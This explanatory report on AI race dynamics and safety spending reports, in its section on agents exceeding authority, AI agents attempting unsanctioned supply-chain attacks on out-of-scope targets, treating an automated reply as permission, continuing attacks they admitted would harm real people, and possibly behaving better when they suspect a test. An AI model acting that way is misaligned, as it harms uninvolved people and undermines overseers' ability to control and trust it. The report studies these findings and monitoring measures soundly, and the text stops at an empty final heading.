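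*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development* provides weaker evidence on race position than its title suggests. After a round in which both players had been safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and by about a fifth in another (p = 0.113), and only the first result passes the usual threshold of 0.05. For a player who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the coefficients add up to a small effect in the opposite direction, with leaders slightly more likely to stay unsafe. Fear of falling behind could reasonably explain some of the choices, but not all of them.

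Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that these patterns come from exploratory analyses, which they ran because the registered predictions had failed. The experiment didn't assign reckless rivals at random, so the associations may not be causal. More basically, every player had a rival. Without a group that developed the technology alone, the experiment can't show that competition made anyone act less safely. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the design doesn't test whether people are more or less careful with strangers' safety than with their own earnings.

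Facilitated games are more realistic in some respects. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players act as governments and technology companies that are developing increasingly powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Companies generally ended up in a race. They stressed safety when dealing with governments but often gave it a low priority internally. Cooperation usually required governments to step in, and deception was common even after players had agreed to slow down. Several teams often reached the most powerful AI at the same time, which is hard to reconcile with the winner-takes-all prize in many race models.

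This is weaker evidence than the laboratory race, although the game is more realistic. The findings are what three senior facilitators remembered when an independent expert questioned them, so words such as "often" are not based on counts. The game puts players in race-like conditions, and one of its purposes is to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks. A race under those rules is little evidence of whether one would happen without them. Players also lose nothing when their imaginary company causes a disaster. The games are more useful for suggesting what to look for in real companies, such as a gap between what they tell governments and what they do internally.

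### Agents that exceed their authority

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents in one of its cybersecurity exercises had acted against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. It then built a simulation to measure how common such behaviour is. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave models a difficult exercise with a list of permitted targets. They counted the runs in which a model attempted a supply-chain attack, which here meant trying to plant malicious code in an outsider's software to reach the people who depend on it. No user had asked for this, so a real attack would have counted as an accident rather than misuse.

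OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra went this far in 29.2 percent of runs, according to the more exact figures in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3 percent, and the older GPT-5.5 never did, though AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended before the model had got past an obstacle, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

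AISI designed these scenarios to bring the behaviour out, so 29.2 percent is not an estimate of how often Astra's ordinary work ends in an attack. In the scenarios, earlier attempts at the exercise had failed, and internet access appeared to have been left on by mistake. AISI also switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block cyberattacks, and thinks they would probably have stopped much of what it saw. The test therefore measured the model's alignment, through how it behaves by itself, without the other protection around the product.

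A clearer instruction greatly reduced attempted attacks. In ten scenarios that had produced especially high rates in early testing, Astra attempted the attack in 26 of 50 runs. After AISI added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, Astra attempted it in 4 of 49. Adding such a sentence takes little effort, but a model that still breaks an explicit rule in 8 percent of runs needs other restraints as well.

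In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82 percent of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. The only reply was an automated message telling Astra to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 percent of runs it treated this as approval, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated. Astra had the worst record, but it also gave a supervisor the most chances to say no. This suggests that staff time spent answering an agent's questions could prevent some accidents, though AISI didn't test this.

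*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reported results for eight models, again in simulation and without cyber classifiers. The last column of the table gives each model's main reason for not going through with an attack, taken from its written reasoning.

| Model | Developer | Runs with an attempted attack | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
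| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

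Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly stopped because an attack was outside its task or would do harm, while GPT-5.5 mostly ran into obstacles, which a more capable model might have overcome. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may partly explain why attacks became more frequent from GPT-5.5 to Sol and then to Astra. If so, greater capability alone could make such accidents more common.

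The rates are harder to interpret because the models showed suspicion about whether their surroundings were real. In 89 percent of runs, Astra's reasoning at some point described the results it received as fabricated. A model may attack more readily if it treats the victims as imaginary, so Astra's rate could overstate how often it would attack in real use. AISI still considers the behaviour worrying, partly because Astra also attacked targets it had earlier described as likely to be real.

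Anthropic's newer models raised the possibility of an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. The drop from 60 percent to 1 percent or less in the later Anthropic models could therefore mean that Anthropic's alignment work has succeeded, or that the models have become better at recognising a test. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better alignment.

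They also returned to the July incident to test whether better information would have stopped Mythos 5. Starting from the model's own summary of its work, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let it continue in a simulation. It kept attacking in every sample, even though, when asked directly, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models tested also attacked frequently in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would do real harm. A developer that relied on questioning these models would therefore have been falsely reassured.

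OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra. OpenAI states in its safety overview that Astra is less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket, cites a simulation of 54,218 tasks that produced 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 for Sol. But Astra searched for passwords and other credentials more often than Sol.

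Both sets of results can be right, because a model may misbehave less often across a broad range of tasks but more often in the rare situation where an attack seems to be the only way to finish the job. Accidents could come from either kind of misbehaviour, so a developer needs to know how often its agents meet such situations, which AISI's test wasn't designed to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in its September 9 revision, acknowledges that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

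### Help to people who intend harm

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the most rigorous of these experiments on misuse. It was a randomised controlled trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a biology laboratory on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The 77 people in the AI group could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet.

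The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed them. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. With only nine successes, the trial had little chance of detecting anything but a very large effect.

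The results on smaller steps are more favourable to the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. After seeing the data, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

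Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and those with AI came to think less of its help as the weeks went by. In one task, the models frequently suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials.

The trial is evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not make lone beginners capable virologists. It is much weaker evidence that protection against misuse can wait, because models have improved a great deal since then and the trial included neither experts nor teams. Even a modest increase in success would matter if many people tried and one success could do enormous damage. The trial also can't show how effective the classifiers are, because no group used the same models with classifiers switched on.

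The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology made a stronger claim in its December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. It said AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been out of reach. The announcement gives no sample size or comparison group. The claim could be consistent with the trial, since a model could help beginners with particular procedures without getting many of them through a whole sequence.

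In a newer, narrower test on cyberattacks, AISI gave models a hardened simulation of a company's computer network and asked them to take control of its research section. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

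AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding to alarms. An error in the setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

The test measured what the models could do alone, and AISI did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. A skilled criminal who could already break in might only get faster, while an unskilled one might gain a new ability if he could get round the safeguards. An agent that can take over a network on request can also do more damage when it exceeds its instructions, so better cyber capabilities make it more important to prevent both accidents and misuse.

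### The effect of safety spending

None of these experiments measures the effect of a company's safety spending on accidents. AISI compared finished models that differ in capability, training and safety work, so the gap between Astra's rate and Sol's can't be attributed to a change in OpenAI's budget. The test that added a sentence about scope comes closest, because it changed nothing else. But it measured only how one precaution affected attempted attacks in a simulation, in scenarios that AISI had picked for their high rates.

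A developer could extend that approach to precautions that cost real money by running the same agents on the same tasks with and without a monitor, or with and without a person to answer requests for permission. It could record the harmful actions that got through and the computing power, staff time and delay that each precaution added. This would not measure the effect of competition, which would require evidence on how companies change their precautions when a rival gets close.

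The results don't show how to divide effort between preventing accidents and preventing misuse either. An attempted attack in 29.2 percent of provoked runs can't be compared directly with a 1.4-fold improvement in laboratory tasks. Converting both into expected harm would require knowing how often agents in real use meet such provocations, how many people would try to make a weapon if a model helped them, and how much damage would follow in each case.

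## What other industries show about competition, money and accidents

Unlike AI, the airline, manufacturing and power industries have many firms, decades of official accident records, and changes in profit, debt and competition that reached different firms at different times. Researchers can therefore compare firms under more pressure with firms under less. These comparisons are weaker evidence than an experiment because the pressure wasn't assigned at random, but they measure real harm rather than choices in a game. In these industries, accidents are fairly consistently more common when firms are short of money, but the evidence on competition is mixed.

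### Shortage of money

In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) compared the accidents of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 with each airline's operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) in the previous year. She used the previous year's margin so that the cost of an accident couldn't explain the low profit. She also allowed for flight length, experience, foreign and Alaskan routes, and changes that affected all airlines in a given year. A margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4 percent fewer accidents, though this main estimate falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

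When Rose compared each airline only with its own record over time, the link between profit and safety became stronger and more precise. This suggests that the link doesn't exist only because well-managed airlines both earn more and crash less. It was clearest among small airlines. For the largest, she found no clear effect on accidents, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or because the regulator watched them more closely.

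BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports a different pattern in a later study by Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below target, and every 10 percent of distance from the target went with a 7 percent lower likelihood of an accident. If this is right, airlines are most dangerous when they are close to the target, where a small saving might be enough to reach it.

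*Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) used government injury records from 25,380 American workplaces belonging to 2,251 companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation, or 22 percent of its assets, its injury rate was 5.6 percent higher the following year. (The paper's introduction calls this 5.6 percentage points, but the calculation shows it is a share of the average rate.) The average workplace had about four injuries per 100 employees a year, so the increase is roughly one extra injury a year for every 430 employees. Cohn and Wardlaw note that this is larger than existing estimates of the effect of a safety inspection that ends in a fine.

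The researchers don't regard the link with debt as strong evidence of causation, so they also examined three events that changed how much cash companies had. A tax break in 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home cheaply. The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies whose debts happened to fall due then. Swings in the oil price changed the cash available to oil producers' non-oil businesses. More cash generally meant fewer injuries, especially in companies with heavy debts. The oil test covers only 150 affected workplaces owned by 19 companies. But the three events affected largely different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all the results.

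In contrast, an earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, though Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that a company can cut safety spending without breaking a rule. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) supports Cohn and Wardlaw's result. It examines companies that had broken the terms of their loans, which gives creditors power to press for cost cuts, and finds that this pressure made workplaces less safe.

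### When delay is expensive

*Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) separates the effect of having more money from the effect of pressure to produce by studying American metal mines, whose income depends on world prices. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety, but it also makes every hour of stopped production more expensive. Injuries and breaches of safety rules both rose substantially when prices went up, while changes that only gave mines more cash reduced injuries.

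This result may be the most relevant one for AI developers with wealthy investors, because the airline and factory studies mainly concern firms short of cash. If a month's delay could make a developer lose its lead, it is in a similar position to a mine during a boom. More money would then help only if the developer was also willing to stop work for safety reasons.

### Competition in two regulated markets

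The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, and many people expected the resulting competition to make flying more dangerous. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards. She did not treat this as an argument for or against deregulation, partly because her study doesn't estimate how deregulation changed airlines' profits.

Nuclear power offers a clearer comparison. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold or transferred about half of the country's reactors to companies that sell electricity at market prices, while the rest stayed under price regulation. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the changes at the two groups of reactors and found that safety improved at those that had moved to the market. Hausman (2013), in *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics*, an earlier version of the study, gives these estimates:

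| Measure | Change after the move to the market |
|---|---|
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | −17% |
| Fires | −46% |
| Serious enforcement actions by the regulator | −35% |
| Total radiation exposure of workers | −25% |
| Average radiation exposure per worker | −18% |

The estimates for the first three measures are imprecise because such events are rare, but they rule out even moderate increases at the usual confidence level. Reactors that moved to the market also ran more of the time, which exposed them to more chances of a fault.

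In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) later corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of such research. They found much smaller effects on unplanned shutdowns, and these were no longer significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. It is therefore doubtful that competition made reactors safer, but the correction does not show that competition made them more dangerous.

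Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is cheap to run once built, so every day of shutdown loses its owner a large profit. Under price regulation, a utility could often pass the cost of an outage on to its customers. In a summary of the research for the London School of Economics, Hausman (2014) stresses that this incentive depends on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She also warns that the risk of a catastrophe can't be measured directly, and that an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs.

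Competition had the opposite effect in vehicle testing. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at 11,423 private stations in New York State between 2007 and 2010. The state fixed the price of a test, so stations couldn't compete on price, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should have failed. Failing a car made its owner 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and the station could lose profitable repair work as a result.

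Each additional rival station within 0.2 miles raised a car's chance of passing by 0.07 percentage points, or about 0.09 after Bennett and colleagues allowed for the cars' age, mileage, model and location. Since only 7 percent of cars fail, stations with one more rival nearby passed roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The effect is small compared with earlier estimates, mostly based on an older type of test, that stations fraudulently pass 20 to 50 percent of the cars that should fail. Competition from nearby stations was evidently only one reason for cheating.

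Several details suggest that stations were cheating rather than testing better-maintained cars. The effect appeared in cars built before 2001, whose test was easier to manipulate, but hardly at all in newer ones. It was several times as strong at stations new to the business as at established ones. At stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby stations. They fell instead, so areas with many stations may also have differed in ways unrelated to competition.

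The contrast between reactors and testing stations fits the earlier point that markets give firms little reason to prevent harm to outsiders. A reactor's owner loses money when it shuts down, whereas passing a polluting car suits both the testing station and the driver. Even in aviation, where customers share the danger, safety "rarely figures into overt inter-firm rivalry", as Savage observes in a chapter on the economics of airline safety.

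### The Boeing 737 MAX

Statistics can link pressure to accidents but seldom show how it affects decisions inside a company. The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-documented recent example of those effects. In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, announced the A320neo, a short-haul airliner with new engines that would burn about 15 percent less fuel. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft. In July 2011 American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for years, ordered 260 aircraft from Airbus. Within six weeks Boeing's board approved the quicker option of putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s.

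The 737 stands low on the ground, so Boeing had to mount the larger engines further forward and higher up. This made the nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. To correct this, engineers added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. They first designed it for rare high-speed manoeuvres and had it check two kinds of sensor. In 2016 they extended it to low speeds, made it about four times as powerful and let it act on a single sensor that measured the angle of the airflow.

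Boeing promised airlines that pilots of older 737s could fly the MAX without simulator training, and agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the regulator required it. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting include a warning that describing MCAS, a piece of flight-control software, as a new function could lead to more certification work and more training. Boeing later persuaded the regulator to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Two MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On each flight, a false reading from one sensor had caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

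The majority staff of the House of Representatives' transport committee published the harshest inquiry, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, in September 2020. They concluded that pressure to compete with the A320neo had led Boeing to cut costs and protect its schedule. They also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who did certification work on the regulator's behalf perceived potential undue pressure. A 2019 review by ten aviation authorities and NASA had also reported signs of such pressure.

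Other official inquiries put less weight on competition. Indonesia's investigators listed nine factors in the first crash, including Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react, the reliance on one sensor, a badly calibrated replacement part and the crew's handling of the emergency. In January 2020 a committee advising the American transport secretary judged the certification system effective overall but recommended improvements.

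The documents are strong evidence that rivalry contributed to these crashes, through the schedule and the promise about training, but they don't show how often rivalry has that result. Airbus developed the A320neo under the same competition, and that aircraft has had no comparable crashes. The A320 sits higher off the ground than the 737, so the new engines caused less difficulty. This suggests that competition is most dangerous for a company that has fallen behind and has to adapt an unsuitable design. Boeing wasn't short of money, since it spent about $40 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2018. In that respect it had more in common with a mine in a boom than with a struggling airline.

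The Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s, is a much less reliable example. In the standard account, from Mark Dowie's article *Pinto Madness* (1977), Ford rushed the car to market to compete with foreign rivals, knew that its fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision, and calculated that paying for deaths would be cheaper than an $11 repair. Gary Schwartz challenged much of this in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991). He pointed out that the calculation was part of Ford's argument to the regulator about a proposed rule, and that it concerned fuel leaks in rollovers and covered American cars in general. Regulators had counted 27 deaths in rear-collision fires, while Dowie had claimed at least 500. Schwartz accepted that the Pinto did worse than similar cars in such fires, but its overall death rate was not unusual.

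### Deliberate abuse

The studies of airlines, workplaces and reactors are about accidents, so they offer little evidence about misuse. The research on emissions tests is more relevant, because testing stations enforce a rule that some of their customers want to evade. AI developers are in a similar position when they refuse requests or check accounts. If competition works the same way for them, they will be most lenient where customers can easily switch providers, and newcomers will be more lenient than established companies.

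The comparison with New York's testing stations is imperfect. A driver who wants a passing result doesn't want to hurt anyone, and AI companies can compete on price and quality more freely than the stations could. An AI company also earns little from criminals, so if it relaxes its filters, it is more likely doing so to keep the many honest customers they wrongly block. *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, from Kellogg Insight, describes research that links fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions by carmakers. Because the carmakers themselves broke the rules, the finding bears on whether developers can be trusted to report their own tests, not on misuse by customers.

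Airport security is a more direct example of protection against attackers. Until late 2001, American airlines were responsible for screening passengers and usually hired contractors to do it. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in June 2000 that turnover among screeners averaged 126 percent a year at 19 large airports, and blamed low pay and poor benefits. Screeners had missed 20 percent of dangerous objects in tests in 1987. Yet the same airlines had greatly reduced their accident rates since the 1950s. Airlines had enough accidents to learn from but few attacks, and passengers could hardly tell which airline paid for better screening.

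After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress gave airport screening to a federal agency. Better-paid screeners might not have stopped the hijackers, because the rules then allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches. There were also no airlines without competitors to compare, so the poor screening may have been due more to weak rules than to competition. Still, the case shows that an industry can become good at preventing accidents while its protection against deliberate attack remains poor.

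### How far the results apply to AI

Hausman's results don't show that competition would be harmless in AI. One reason is that her explanation depends on the power of the American nuclear regulator, which stations inspectors at plants and can shut them down. No American agency has comparable power over AI developers, so an unsafe AI system may go on earning money.

Liability also differs between nuclear power and AI. In 2010, nuclear operators had to buy $375 million of private insurance, and after a large accident every operator would have had to contribute up to about $112 million for each of its reactors. With 104 reactors, the common fund came to almost $12 billion. Each company therefore had a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety. The industry had set up its own body to inspect reactors after the Three Mile Island accident. AI developers have no such common fund, so one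 company's accident may benefit its competitors.

Older industries also know much more about how their systems fail. The shutdowns that Hausman counted account for a large part of the known ways internal faults could damage a reactor core. Nobody has a comparable list for AI agents, so a developer can't be sure which minor failures to count. AI also changes faster. Boeing took almost six years to bring the MAX from approval to first delivery, while AI companies often replace their leading models within months, before anyone has much experience with the old ones. Speed can also help, since a developer can withdraw a faulty model from its own servers within hours, whereas the MAX was grounded in the United States for 20 months.

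The hardest difference to allow for is the size of the largest possible loss. The statistical studies all measure fairly common events, and their results apply to disasters only if both have the same causes. Even in a mature industry, they may not. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel chaired by James Baker found that BP had taken its low rate of personal injuries as a sign that its processes were safe. But slips and falls have different causes from explosions, so a company can reduce them without making an explosion less likely. Similarly, getting coding agents to delete fewer files by mistake doesn't necessarily make a more capable agent less likely to break out of a test environment.

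## What AI companies devote to preventing accidents

None of the leading AI developers appears to publish a yearly figure for safety spending, let alone for accident prevention. This makes them harder to study than airlines, whose profits and accidents Rose could compare because both were on the public record. The available evidence consists of scattered percentages, staff numbers and delays, most of which OpenAI and Anthropic reported about themselves in the second half of 2026.

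### Money

Anthropic's finances are the best documented, because it issued a prospectus before going public in November 2026. But Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*, found no figure for safety research in the draft they read. Anthropic told investors that safety work was "resource-intensive", that it had to divide limited funds between safety, computing power and expensive staff, and that the returns on its safety investments were unclear.

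Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for the computing power to train and run its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure and took in $16.3 billion in revenue, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

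A shortage of money is unlikely to limit Anthropic's safety work. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz's close reading of the public filing, notes that the company held almost $132 billion in cash and short-term investments on June 30. Anthropic can't spend that money freely, because it has also promised to pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. But the salaries of a few hundred more safety researchers would be tiny beside either sum, whereas stopping work to prevent accidents would be expensive.

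Anthropic warned in the prospectus that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that don't take similar precautions. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* quotes this passage and adds that more than 80 percent of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. A model that arrives six weeks late could therefore miss a good part of the period when it would sell best. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow development only if the rest of the industry did too.

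None of these statements includes an estimate of what a month's delay would cost. A prospectus is also a legal document that lists every risk investors might later complain about, so Anthropic's is good evidence that the company recognises the pressure to move fast, but weaker evidence that it gives in. OpenAI's filing for a share sale is still confidential, so the public can't examine its accounts for safety spending.

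### Computing power

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety in July 2023. It pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to Superalignment, a team it had set up to find ways of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. About six people who knew the team's work said that it never received anything close to that amount, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, days after the team's two leaders left, and reassigned the remaining 25 or so members.

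Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to him. But Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". The sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Most said it had worsened after the board tried and failed to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, while one said it had existed from the start.

The pledge was also too vague to enforce. One source said nobody had told the team whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year for four years, or very little until the last year. The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was based on OpenAI's computing power in July 2023. If that power doubled every year, a team that received 5 percent of the July 2023 amount each year would have had about 0.6 percent of the total by July 2026. According to Windows Central's *Sam Altman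 re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, Altman later restated the pledge as 20 percent for safety work in general. That could include filters against malicious users.

There is some direct evidence that rivalry affects who gets computing power. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, after Google's Gemini 3 had outperformed OpenAI's model on independent tests. The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026) reports that researchers must apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that those who didn't work on language models often received nothing, or too little to test their ideas. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected this account and said that long-term research still received most of the company's computing power. The teams that reportedly received too little included those working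 on video and images. The article doesn't establish that safety teams were also affected, so it supports only the broader claim that a competitor's success can change how a developer uses its chips.

More exact figures appeared later in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, estimates the cost of monitoring. *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* (2026) summarises an interview with MIT Technology Review in which Chen gave another figure. In September, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and The Indian Express reported its main results in *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. The companies produced all of these figures themselves.

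| Figure | Date | What it is a percentage of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20% extra for monitoring at OpenAI | August 2026 | The computing power used to run the models being monitored | OpenAI |
| 5–10% moved from training towards safety at OpenAI | September 2026 | OpenAI's computing resources | Chen, in an interview |
| About 6% for safety work at Anthropic | One week in July 2026 | Anthropic's computing power for AI research | The Indian Express |

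The 20 percent is the computing power that safety monitoring adds to certain work, not the share of OpenAI's total computing power that goes to safety. It applies to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and evaluations of models that can use tools and are at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to all use of the more capable Astra with tools. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI won't charge customers for this, so the company bears the cost for as long as its agents run.

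Chen's 5 to 10 percent may include that same monitoring. If the monitored work took a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, monitoring it would use another 5 percent of the total, the bottom of Chen's range. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had already reported in August that the company was shifting resources towards safety, which is probably at least partly the shift Chen described. Chen's figure is the amount moved, so it doesn't show how much safety work received before or whether OpenAI has now reached the 20 percent that Altman restated.

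Anthropic's 6 percent figure covers only July 13 to 20. The company considers it a low estimate, because work that advanced safety and capability equally counted as capability work. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports another of Anthropic's caveats, that some safety research needs human expertise more than chips. Reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, means. The Indian Express describes it as safety's share of the research that AI carried out, whereas EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research computing that went to AI-driven work.

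If that week was typical and all of Anthropic's $8.95 billion for computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 had gone to research, safety's 6 percent would have been about $540 million, or 3 percent of revenue. The actual amount under Anthropic's counting rule must be lower, because much of the $8.95 billion paid for running Claude for customers. The estimate excludes salaries.

Neither Chen's figure nor Anthropic's 6 percent separates work on preventing accidents from work on preventing misuse. Of the three figures, only OpenAI's monitoring overhead clearly counts as accident prevention, because the monitors watch the company's own agents.

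OpenAI also measured how its chip use changed when it restricted a dangerous model. On August 7 it found early evidence that Astra might be able to carry out severe cyberattacks, and it required more secure environments for the model. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent and offset about 85 percent of the drop, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Total use in the workloads OpenAI analysed therefore fell by only about 2 percent. Using the most dangerous model less may still have reduced the risk, and some of the extra work on other models may have been safety research, but slowing one model doesn't automatically move its chips to safety work.

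### Staff

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. It had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* lists the projects as alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, so some of these people may be working to prevent misuse rather than accidents.

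Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz, so 100 people are just under 2 percent of its staff and probably a larger share of its technical staff. It's harder to judge how much they add to safety without knowing how many people already worked on it, since 100 newcomers would double a team of 100 but enlarge a team of 1,000 by only a tenth. Newcomers from other teams may need time to become useful, although an engineer who built a training system may be well placed to secure it.

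Automated systems now do much of the daily supervision. In August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and an automated monitor screened every action before the agent took it. A second automated system reviewed the records afterwards and sent about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers, according to Business Today. A small team can handle that many cases, but it sees only those the automated systems select.

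Descriptions of OpenAI's safety work are easier to find than counts of its safety staff. Mia Glaese, who oversees the company's model evaluations and alignment work, called the response to the summer's incidents "an all-hands-on-deck effort" in an interview with Ruwitch (2026), in *OpenAI says it will slow its AI model development*. An emergency effort can involve many people without adding any permanent safety posts. OpenAI has also lost safety staff. When it dissolved the Superalignment team, Kahn counted at least six safety researchers, besides the team's two leaders, who had recently left the company.

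### Time and authority

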